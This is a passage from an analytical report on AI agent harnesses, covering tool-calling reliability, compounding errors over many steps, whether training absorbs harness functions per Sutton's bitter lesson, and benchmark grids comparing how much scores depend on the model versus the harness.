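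This was less successful on OOLONG, where the system has to classify many short passages before it can answer a question about all of them. No simple program can make those judgements. The harness that did best lets the model's program call a language model on small pieces of the input, so in effect the model made a tool that had a language model inside it.

Writing code therefore extends a model to tasks whose procedure it can state, but not to tasks that require access it lacks.

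### Whether the core can use the tools

Karpas and colleagues tested the step at which a model hands a problem to a tool. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. The model trained only on one-digit numbers but reached 100% accuracy on nine-digit addition. GPT-3, without a calculator, solved 80.4% of three-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit ones.

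The same experiments showed how easily the handover from model to calculator could fail. When the researchers trained the model on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy fell to 15.6%. The calculator did the arithmetic correctly every time, so all the errors came from the input the model gave it.

Newer models can also make errors when they write tool calls. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026) relayed a report by the programmer Armin Ronacher that two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, added nonexistent input fields when they called the editing tool in Pi, a coding harness not made by Anthropic. The newsletter attributes the errors to reinforcement learning on the built-in tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, training a model to use one set of tools can make it worse at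 using another.

Models can also misread what a tool returns. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real responses from services such as hotel booking and product search. The responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service, and the highest accuracy was 77%. Accuracy fell as responses grew longer. For questions that required filtering or combining entries, every model did better when it wrote a program to find the answer than when it answered directly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

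Using tools well takes more than writing well-formed calls. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that xLAM-2-8B, a Salesforce model with eight billion parameters, was better at tool calling than GPT-4o. But the investor Tunguz says that small models trained only to select tools fail in practice because they know too little about the world, and he names xLAM as an example. He gives no figures for those failures. The two claims are compatible, because a model may write correct calls without being good at recognising when it needs one.

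Writers disagree similarly about popular agents. Miessler (2025), in *Claude Code is the Biggest AI Development Since ChatGPT*, attributes Claude Code's quality to its scaffolding, not its model's intelligence. By contrast, *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* attributes the success of the agent OpenClaw mainly to a better core model, Claude Opus 4.5, which could chain tools and recover from errors. Neither writer reports a test that changes only the model or only the harness.

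Several benchmarks test how well models choose and combine real MCP tools. MCP-Universe has multi-step tasks that draw on 133 tools from 11 servers, and MCP-Atlas has similar tasks with 220 tools from 36 servers. LiveMCPBench, with 527 tools from 70 servers, puts more emphasis on finding the right tools. Researchers selected the servers in all three, and even LiveMCPBench has only about 0.04% as many tools as Tang and colleagues found. A high score therefore would not show that a model can cope with the open ecosystem, where some of the projects behind the 18 Gmail tools had gone more than a year without an update.

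### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a series of tool calls, as they do over moves on a memory tape. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. The task's chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 steps, it is about 0.6%.

This calculation leaves out error recovery. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and d the share of failures that the system notices. If the system retries a failed step once, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the chance of getting through the step is

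p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.9, this comes to about 99.3% per step, which raises the success rate over ten steps from 60% to 93%. The system could take about 70 steps before its chance of success fell to 60%. If it detected only half of its failures, the success rate over ten steps would be 77%.

Recovery therefore depends on noticing errors, and some are much easier to notice than others. In the Salesforce system that Prasad describes, a component that fails returns a structured error, and the system can use another method, such as reasoning in text when a database tool fails. But a flight search for Barcelona in Venezuela returns valid flights, and nothing in the result indicates that the user meant the city in Spain. Kate and colleagues found similar errors in programs that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. The programs almost always ran without crashing, so the wrong answers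 came mostly from misunderstanding the question or the data.

Recovery also fails if the model repeats the same misunderstanding on every retry. And some actions are hard to reverse. A system can easily rerun a search, but it may not be able to cancel a ticket or take back an email.

The calculation also assumes that later steps are as reliable as earlier ones. In many harnesses, later steps are less reliable because every call and result stays in the context, so the model must work with an increasingly long and unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues tested a harness that avoids this, the Recursive Language Model. It keeps long material outside the main model's context and uses separate model calls to process small pieces, so each call resembles something the model can already do. In this harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short training tasks. The plain model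 often did better in training but fell behind on the long versions. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the plain model, because some long tasks did not fit in its normal context window and the researchers had to extend the window.

Dividing the work also changes how much an error affects the result. If a system classifies 1,000 passages separately and then counts the results, one wrong label changes the count by one. If each step instead uses the previous result, one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. The benefit is therefore greatest for tasks that split into independent pieces.

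The model still had to learn how to divide the work. Zhang and colleagues trained it inside the harness, and what it learned carried over to related tasks, for example from classifying questions to identifying spam. In another experiment, they trained a different core model, Qwen3.8-27B, on synthetic exercises in using the same harness. The model's performance on a set of difficult tasks improved by 26.9% on average.

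### Whether more tools can do harm

The guarantee in *MRKL Systems* covers the experts but not the whole system. A new currency converter can't damage the calculator, because they are separate programs. But developers have to retrain the router whenever they add an expert, and the retrained router might send some sums to the currency converter. The system would then be worse at arithmetic even though the calculator hadn't changed.

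In most current products the core model does the router's job, and each new tool gives it one more description to consider. Tang and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of these descriptions matters by giving four models the MCP-Atlas tasks, with the candidate tools either in a flat list or grouped by function. All four models completed more tasks when the tools were grouped, and the gain reached 12 percentage points when there were many candidates. The arrangement should make little difference if extra tools are harmless, so the result suggests that they do some harm and that good organisation can undo part of it.

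Extra components can make a system slower too. Prasad reports that after 15 minutes without use, one Salesforce agent took about 180 seconds to start, because a language model that took 150 seconds to load had to wait 30 seconds for a search component to load first. Loading components in advance cut the delay to about 65 seconds. Once the components were running, coordinating them added less than 2% to the response time. With enough engineering, a system can grow without becoming much slower, but this doesn't guarantee that new tools never do harm.

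### The version that survives

The evidence supports the narrower argument that a capable core model with suitable tools can do many tasks that need current information, access to other software, or more exact computation and memory than the model has on its own. The system does best when the work divides into parts and it can check the results. This covers much office work and programming, but not everything a generally capable system would have to do.

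The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the core can choose, combine and correct tools. The reply that a model can make its own tools depends on how well the core writes code. A growing collection of tools remains useful only if the core, or a search step that supports it, can find the right one. To meet Chollet's objection, the core has to quickly learn unfamiliar tools that nobody selected for the task. A core model that could do all this would already have much of the general capability that the tools are supposed to provide.

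## The argument that capability should be built into the core

If tools are only as useful as the core model that calls them, developers might do better to improve the core and expect most tools to become unnecessary. People who hold this view usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run.

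Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and overtook programs that encoded researchers' understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton finds the pattern in speech recognition and computer vision too. Building in human knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

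Sutton does not discuss plug-ins or harnesses. Applying his lesson to them takes three premises:

1. General methods that use more computation outlast structure that people build by hand.
2. Extensions to a language model are structure that people build by hand.
3. Whatever such structure does for a model, a larger or better-trained model can learn to do without it.

If all three hold, training will eventually absorb the extensions. Sutton argues only for the first, and his evidence is historical.

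### What researchers at the laboratories expect

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, predicted in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that harnesses would be "washed away by scale", and routers too. He accepts that both are useful for now, but advises developers not to spend six months on something that may be obsolete six months later.

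Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, takes a similar view. According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, his team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. He describes a constant choice between engineering work that might add 10 to 20% in some domain and waiting for the next model. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he says that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

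The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports that the team has also been removing standing instructions as the models improve. The newsletter's main example is a single instruction that led Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 100,000 lines of code in another programming language. But the job took 11 days and thousands of agents working in parallel, so even with very short instructions, the model presumably still needed a harness to start those agents and track their work.

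Prithvi Rajasekaran, also at Anthropic, makes a more limited claim. *The Latticework* (2026) quotes him as saying that each component of a harness depends on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions quickly go out of date. Zapvol's *Agent = Model + Harness* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so harnesses restarted it with a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the restarts became useless.

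Removing outdated components does not mean that the whole harness will disappear. A blog post about the same Anthropic work takes this position in its title, *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for it. The paper considered the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable model could construct its own procedures, but found that supplied procedures still mattered with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. A procedure called stop-and-report raised average scores in two sets of interactive puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze, but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

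### How training absorbed prompted reasoning

Reasoning is the best example of absorption so far. Before 2024, developers wrote prompts that told models to think step by step, and built harnesses that called a model many times to propose, criticise and revise an answer. Brown recalls that a lot of engineering went into these systems around the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Brown says developers can give these models the same question without scaffolding, and that the old scaffolding often makes them worse.

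Reasoning fits Sutton's pattern well because a general method replaced a collection of hand-written ones. Brown's Stanford slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), call reasoning a new dimension of scaling because it uses more computation on each answer and not only on training. Reasoning also required a capable core, and Brown thinks the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2.

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model can learn to do what its harness does. They trained very small models, with about 680,000 parameters, to write correctly nested brackets and to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then added a harness that let the model search and undo bad steps, and trained a second model on transcripts of the results.

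Students of the same size never matched the original model with its harness, even when the researchers changed the amount of data, the length of training or the format of the transcripts. Larger students caught up and eventually did better. On problems like those in its training data, a student of the original size could match the original model with a simpler harness that deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error.

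The researchers saw a similar pattern on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt. Its harness raised accuracy to 43.6% by making 64 separate attempts and combining them in groups of four until one solution remained, which took 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. A student of the same size, answering in one pass, reached only about 36%. A student with four billion parameters matched the harness's accuracy, but a model of that size is also better at mathematics to begin with, so its score does not show how much of the harness it had learned.

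Gai and colleagues also prove a limit on absorption. They consider the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of N points joined by one-way links. The core model can only answer whether a link runs from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about links from each of them. This takes at most N² queries, or a million for a network of 1,000 points.

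A student without the harness has to work out the answer from the whole network. By the theorem, no student with a fixed number of layers can do this for every network if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The proof assumes that NL, a class of problems that includes path-finding, is not contained in TC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth can compute. Most specialists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

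The theorem allows only very short reasoning. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a student with an input of a million symbols would get 20 tokens of reasoning, or some fixed multiple of that, while current reasoning models write thousands of tokens. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues gave a small model arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to evaluate. Models trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the harness, while those trained to write only a few did much worse.

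These results support the third premise for procedures, but they also show that absorption uses up parameters or tokens. Some harnesses can still help a stronger core. QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, gained from a harness that made 40 calls, although it showed no measurable gain from harnesses that made seven or fewer.

### How training absorbed tool routines

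Developers once had to write rules for when a model should use a tool, or train it on many human-written examples. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) found a way for a model to produce most of the examples itself. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translation system and a question-answering system.

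The model first read ordinary web text and, guided by a few demonstrations, inserted tool calls where they might help. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for example, dividing the numbers helps to predict "29%". In symbols, they kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the error without the result (with or without the call, whichever is lower), and τ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in it.

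On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no calculator, scored 14.0%. With its tools switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8%, about double the 7.5% scored by GPT-J, the model it was built on. Schick and colleagues suggest that training on so many calculations had improved the model's own arithmetic. Using the calculator added about 26 points more.

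In one of the tests, a larger core model did better than a smaller one with a tool. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 65.9% from memory, while Toolformer scored 48.8% with Wikipedia search. The search engine was crude, and Toolformer could make only one call per question, so it could not try a better query or pass one tool's output to another.

To test the effect of size, the researchers repeated the training on four smaller models. Tools gave little benefit below about 775 million parameters, except for the Wikipedia search, which was easier to use. Above that size, models improved both at answering without tools and at using them, and the gap between their performance with and without tools was still large in the biggest model. If training were building the tools' abilities into the model, that gap should have narrowed. However, the biggest model was tiny by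 current standards and had no training in long reasoning.

Since then, developers have increasingly taught tool use through reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* why prompting isn't enough for reasoning models. When they told Qwen3 models to use Python, the instruction affected the final answer but not the long reasoning before it. Reinforcement learning with such a prompt didn't help, and a four-billion-parameter model still made no tool calls.

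Their solution was to insert hints during training. At points where the model was uncertain how to continue, the software added a short phrase that ended with the opening of a code block, so the model had to write code. The software ran the code and let the model finish, which produced a tree of eight attempts at each problem. Each branch then received a credit of

(r − r_root) + (r − r_parent)

where r is the share of attempts through that branch that reached the right answer, r_root is the share for the whole tree and r_parent is the share at the point where the branch began. If half of all attempts succeed, and half of those from a certain point, a code branch that always succeeds gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a text branch that always fails gets −1.

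After training, the model needed no hints and ran code about ten times per problem. It solved 73.5% of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, compared with 52.2% before training. But a version trained with reinforcement learning on text alone reached 69.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the interpreter. On the 2025 problems, the version with the interpreter reached 65.6% and the text-only version 61.5%. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the version with the interpreter led by a little over one problem in both years.

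Li and colleagues also trained the same model with Lin and Xu's method, which provides some of the comparison missing from Lin and Xu's paper. On first attempts, the resulting model beat the text-only version by 1.4 points on the 2024 problems and 2.4 points on the 2025 problems. When both had eight attempts, it led by 1.9 points on the 2024 problems but trailed by 6.1 on the 2025 problems. Training the core therefore seems to matter more than attaching an interpreter on competition mathematics.

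The model learned the routine for using the tool during training, but the interpreter stayed outside the model. The model came to depend on it more, going from no calls to about ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes what can happen when such a tool is missing. In harness distillation, a model practises in a specialised harness and then has to work in an ordinary one. In the simplest version, the model kept calling tools that the ordinary harness did not have, and its score on a chemistry task stayed at 12%.

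### Code in place of a special call format

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies Sutton's lesson to the format of tool calls. Most models request tools in JSON, the structured format used in the flight search call at the start of this report. The alternative is to present each tool as a Python function and let the model write a short program that calls it, since a model that can already program should not need a special format.

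The researchers compared the two formats on 309 entries from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. They tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Ten scored higher with code, one scored the same and three scored lower.

This is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The 95% confidence intervals extend about four or five points on either side of each score, and most of the gains were no larger than that. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which gained 10.6 points each, improved enough for the intervals not to overlap. Both had done badly with JSON, scoring 72.2% and 73.5%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 81.9%. They reached 82.8% and 84.1% with code, so much of their gain made up for that weakness.

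The three models that did worse lost 20 to 27 points. They wrote a backslash and the letter n where the program needed a real line break, and Python rejected the result. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which does not make the mistake, although Patel and colleagues describe the three as older models.

Across all 14 models, JSON averaged 78.6% and code averaged 77.0%. Without the three models that failed, code would lead by about four points. A few lines of code in the harness could probably correct the line breaks, but the bitter lesson is that developers should not rely on such hand-built fixes.

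Another test involved chains of calls, in which one tool's result becomes the next tool's input. One task was to calculate the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The functions in this benchmark only return the inputs they receive, so the model called the circumference function, worked out 2π × 7 ≈ 43.98 in its own program and passed that to the second function. This worked because the model knew the formula, but it could not have supplied an air fare this way. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement from 80.8% to 96.2% on these chains may therefore not carry over to tools that return real results.

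Code had a clearer advantage when a task required very many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 calls at once in JSON but failed every task that required 100. With code, it completed them all. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, when it could write code to filter what its tools returned. The model took over filtering that the harness would otherwise have done, but it still needed the search tool and somewhere to run the code.

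### Harnesses that nobody wrote by hand

The second premise is also open to question, because software can learn a harness. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), the model and its tools stay fixed and only the harness code changes. The system starts with a minimal harness that contains no complete strategy, rewrites it based on practice tasks, and uses a separate set of tasks to decide which versions to keep.

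In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model writes the harness for a weaker one. The best harness raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912 on tasks about what other people believe, close to the 0.939 achieved with a harness based on human ideas. The benefit was smaller for stronger target models because they had fewer errors to correct.

Sutton's essay is compatible with such harnesses. He objects to building in what people have discovered, and wants systems that make discoveries themselves. He names both search and learning as methods that scale, and he says learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. A learned harness that searches over a model's answers would satisfy him as well as a larger network would. His lesson is about how people arrive at a capability, and it doesn't specify whether that capability should be in the weights.

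### Procedures, computation and access

Whether the third premise holds depends on what an extension supplies. Some extensions supply procedures, such as how to test a website or when to search again. Training can build procedures into the model, as it did with step-by-step reasoning.

Computation can be partly built into the core model. A model can learn arithmetic and carry out an algorithm in text, but it is usually much cheaper to do the work outside the model. The loop over ten million numbers in Lin and Xu's example would take 100 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1,000, while an ordinary computer could run the loop in a few seconds. Cheaper models would reduce the difference, but prices would have to fall by a factor of many thousands to remove it.

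Access covers live data, private records and actions in the world. Toolformer's calendar is a simple example. It returned the current date, which a model cannot learn in training because training happens before the model is used. On questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, the model scored 27.3% with tools and 5.9% without them, while GPT-3 scored 0.8%.

A company could train a model on its private records, but the copy in the weights would start to go out of date immediately. It would also be hard to let one employee see a record while keeping it from another. However good the core model is, it also needs outside systems to take actions such as booking a flight, because only the airline's system can issue the ticket.

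Brown and Cherny argue mostly against giving a model procedures to follow, and both allow that it may need access to outside information. Brown points out that a model without the web either knows a person's date of birth or doesn't, and that thinking for longer won't help. He also expects that the model will often lack companies' own data. In *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, Cherny advises avoiding strict workflows and giving the model a tool to fetch the context it needs.

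### Six plug-ins

*The Bitter Lesson of LLM Extensions* (2025) applies Sutton's title to extensions and describes many real examples. Six of them show how the three kinds differ in practice.

| Extension | What it supplies | Main kind | What training could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's webapp-testing skill | Instructions and a helper script for testing websites in a browser | Procedure | Most of the instructions |
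| Rules file in the code editor Cursor | A project's conventions, such as tabs instead of spaces | Procedure | How to follow conventions, but not which ones a team chose |
| ChatGPT's Code Interpreter | A place to run Python | Computation | Short calculations |
| MCP server for a Postgres database | Queries on the user's data | Access | How to write the queries |
| MCP server for a code repository | The user's current files | Access | How to find the relevant file |
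| MCP server for the hosting service Vercel | Publishing a website | Access | How to prepare the site and correct errors |

The Cursor file is the hardest to classify because its instructions also record private decisions. A better model might infer from the existing code that a project uses tabs, but it couldn't infer that the team decided yesterday to change to spaces. Even with the webapp-testing skill built in, the model would still need a browser and the website.

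The essay predicts that MCP will decline because a capable model with a general-purpose computer can follow plain instructions and write its own commands. Manus, which makes an AI agent, has already done something like this. According to *Agent Harness Engineering*, the company reduced its tools from dozens to fewer than 20 basic functions, and its agent now reaches MCP tools through the command line. This saves space in the context, but the agent still uses the services behind those tools. OpenAI's successive plug-in formats for ChatGPT likewise changed how developers packaged access to outside services, but the model still needed that access.

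If the bitter lesson holds, plug-ins that only tell a model how to do a job will soon become unnecessary, as will much of the harness code that makes up for a model's weaknesses. The lesson gives no reason to expect database connections or booking services to become unnecessary too. A better core model may well call them more often, since it can do more with what they return.

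## How much of measured performance comes from the core

If better core models make most harness code unnecessary, scores should depend less on the harness as models improve. Researchers can test this by running one model in several harnesses. Any difference in score then comes from the harness or from chance. They can also run several models in one harness to see how much the choice of model affects the score. Doing both gives a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness.

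A grid of models and harnesses also shows whether the two affect scores independently. If one harness beats another by five points with every model, that difference can be attributed to the harness. If it raises one model's score and lowers another's, the two factors interact, and no fixed part of the score can be attributed to the harness.

### A grid made from leaderboard entries

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a grid of models and harnesses from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub. For each issue, a system writes a change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. Only 61 of the 134 entries named a single model in a usable form. They covered 30 models and 34 harnesses, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs.

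Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the issues across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median range was 15.6 points. Within a single harness, the median range between models was 12.0 points. The top thirty leaderboard entries lie within 8.8 points of each other, so a change of harness can easily move a model into or out of the top thirty.

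To compare models and harnesses on one scale, Liu and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 20 of the pairs, which connected ten harnesses and seven models:

score = μ + α(harness) + β(model)

Here μ is a baseline, α is what a harness adds or subtracts, and β is what a model adds or subtracts. The best and worst harnesses differed by 37.6 points, and the best and worst models by 47.9. The formula accounts for 98.9% of the variation in the scores, but this is a weak test because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to match.

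Liu and colleagues warn that these ranges are not causal effects. Each team decides what to submit, and a skilled team may both pick a strong model and build a good harness for it. A harness can also change while keeping its name. Three entries that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a harness called epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 issues.

The formula also wrongly assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model. The harnesses Agentless and epam-ai-run swapped ranks when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. In six of nine such comparisons, the interaction between harness and model was too large to attribute to chance.

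### A controlled grid

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) gave 642 programming tasks to three models with publicly available weights, each in three harnesses. They ran all nine combinations themselves, so no team chose which results to submit. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

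| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness changed scores by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling. Dan and colleagues then divided the variance in the 5,778 individual results, each either solved or failed, among the possible causes. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained variation between attempts at the same task.

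### Why a wide range can be a small share

A share of 0.29% is hard to square with a range of 37.6 points until one works out what each figure measures. Suppose two models in two harnesses attempt the same 100 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. These scores are invented:

| System | Easy tasks solved (of 50) | Hard tasks solved (of 50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 in harness A | 48 | 22 | 70% |
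| Model 1 in harness B | 44 | 16 | 60% |
| Model 2 in harness A | 38 | 12 | 50% |
| Model 2 in harness B | 34 | 6 | 40% |

Harness A beats harness B by 10 points with either model, and model 1 beats model 2 by 20 points in either harness. Overall, 55% of attempts succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

The average score is 60% in harness A and 50% in harness B, each five points from the overall average. The harness therefore contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, which is 1.0% of the total. The two models average 65% and 45%, so they contribute 0.10² = 0.01, or 4.0%. The systems solve 82% of the easy half of the tasks and 28% of the hard half, so difficulty contributes 0.27² = 0.0729, or 29.5%. Nearly all the rest is variation among attempts within each half.

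A harness that solves ten more tasks in every hundred accounts for only 1% of the variance, though those ten tasks would matter to someone choosing a harness. The percentage is small because most of the variance in single results is unrelated to which system made the attempt, and because variance is calculated from squared differences, which makes a small difference even smaller.

Averaged over the three models, scores ranged from 92.2% in the Pi harness to 95.2% in OpenCode, and the harness accounts for about 0.3% of the total variance. To explain why one system outperforms another, it is more useful to exclude the variance due to tasks and the unexplained variance. The remaining 3.3% comes from the model, the harness and their interaction. The model accounts for about 80% of that remainder, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

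Even on this basis, the harness matters less in the controlled grid than on the leaderboard, where the harness range was nearly four-fifths of the model range. The different measures therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent conflict.

### The choice of models and harnesses

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly strong models. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original version of SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness used for every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of them.

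The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor, and the 9.5-point gap is for one model in two harnesses. The benchmark was also unreliable enough that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for their revised version. Many of those tasks could reject a correct solution.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that paired each of three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The first harness could not shorten its context, retry a failed tool call or check the model's work. The second shortened the context and retried failed calls. The third also checked each step and could return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

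Moving from the first harness to the third raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model within a harness changed the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. The same calculation as before attributes about 88% of the variance in the nine scores to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction between them. This is almost the reverse of the result from SWE-Bench Pro V2, although both experiments used three models and three harnesses on programming tasks.

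The researchers' choice of models and harnesses can explain the reversal. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed harnesses that differed greatly. Dan and colleagues compared three working harnesses and included one model, Inkling, that was clearly weaker than the others. Without Inkling, the two remaining models differ by 0.9 points on average and the three harnesses by about 0.8, so the choice of model affects scores only slightly more than the choice of harness.

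Zhang and colleagues claim their ratio holds only for models of similar strength. The grid supports that claim, although some of the small differences between models may be due to chance. For a company choosing among the leading models, the choice of harness may well matter more than the choice of model. If the choice is between a leading model and a much weaker one, the company has more to gain from the better core.

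A poor match between harness and task can lower scores far more than these differences suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in SWE-agent, a harness made for software work, and in a generalist harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. A score from a specialised harness is therefore a poor guide to how the same core would do in a harness that has to serve every kind of task.

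### Whether harnesses matter less as models improve

Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores that seem to show the difference between harnesses shrinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in six harnesses, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three openly available harnesses, a range of 4.4 points.

The second group mixes two models. Opus 4 scored 73.2%, and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and 77.6%. Guo and colleagues also mention a score of 67.6% for Opus 4 in mini-SWE-agent. With the models separated, the range is 5.6 points for Opus 4 and 0.8 points for Opus 4.5.

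Each of these ranges comes from only two harnesses, and scores from six harnesses usually span a wider range than scores from two, even if the model is no more sensitive to the harness. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected range for six is about 2.2 times that for two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point range would then be equivalent to about nine points across two harnesses, which is still wider than the range for either Opus model.

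The lowest score in the first group, 33.6%, comes from an entry labelled 20 June 2024, while some of the others used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October of that year. The other five scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a difference of 4.6 points. That range is about as narrow as the one for the two Opus models, so most of the apparent change comes from one early entry.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, offers more recent evidence, and here the harness still makes a large difference:

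| Model | Lowest score and harness | Highest score and harness | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent | 49.6% in Codex CLI | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% in Terminus 2 | 78.4% in SageAgent | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% in Claude Code | 76.4% in Meta-Harness | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% in Gemini CLI | 80.2% in TongAgents | 20.8 |

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in harnesses made by their own developers. The opposite tends to happen on SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores Anthropic and Google reported with their own harnesses were two to four points above the best open-source results. Both sets of scores are self-selected, and outside teams may have tuned their harnesses to Terminal-Bench. The scores at least show that the developer of a core model does not always build the best harness for it.

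Better cores also raised scores a great deal. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5 scored 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%. Among the 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points. That is about the same as the 13.3-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but much less than the 32.6-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

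When scores are close to 100%, a small difference in score can mean a large proportional change in failures. In the grid from SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 failed 2.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 4.0% in Pi, about 70% more. Inkling failed 8.4% in OpenCode and 15.9% in Pi, about 90% more. The change of harness moved Inkling's score by more than four times as many points as Kimi K3's, but the proportional increase in failures was similar for both models.

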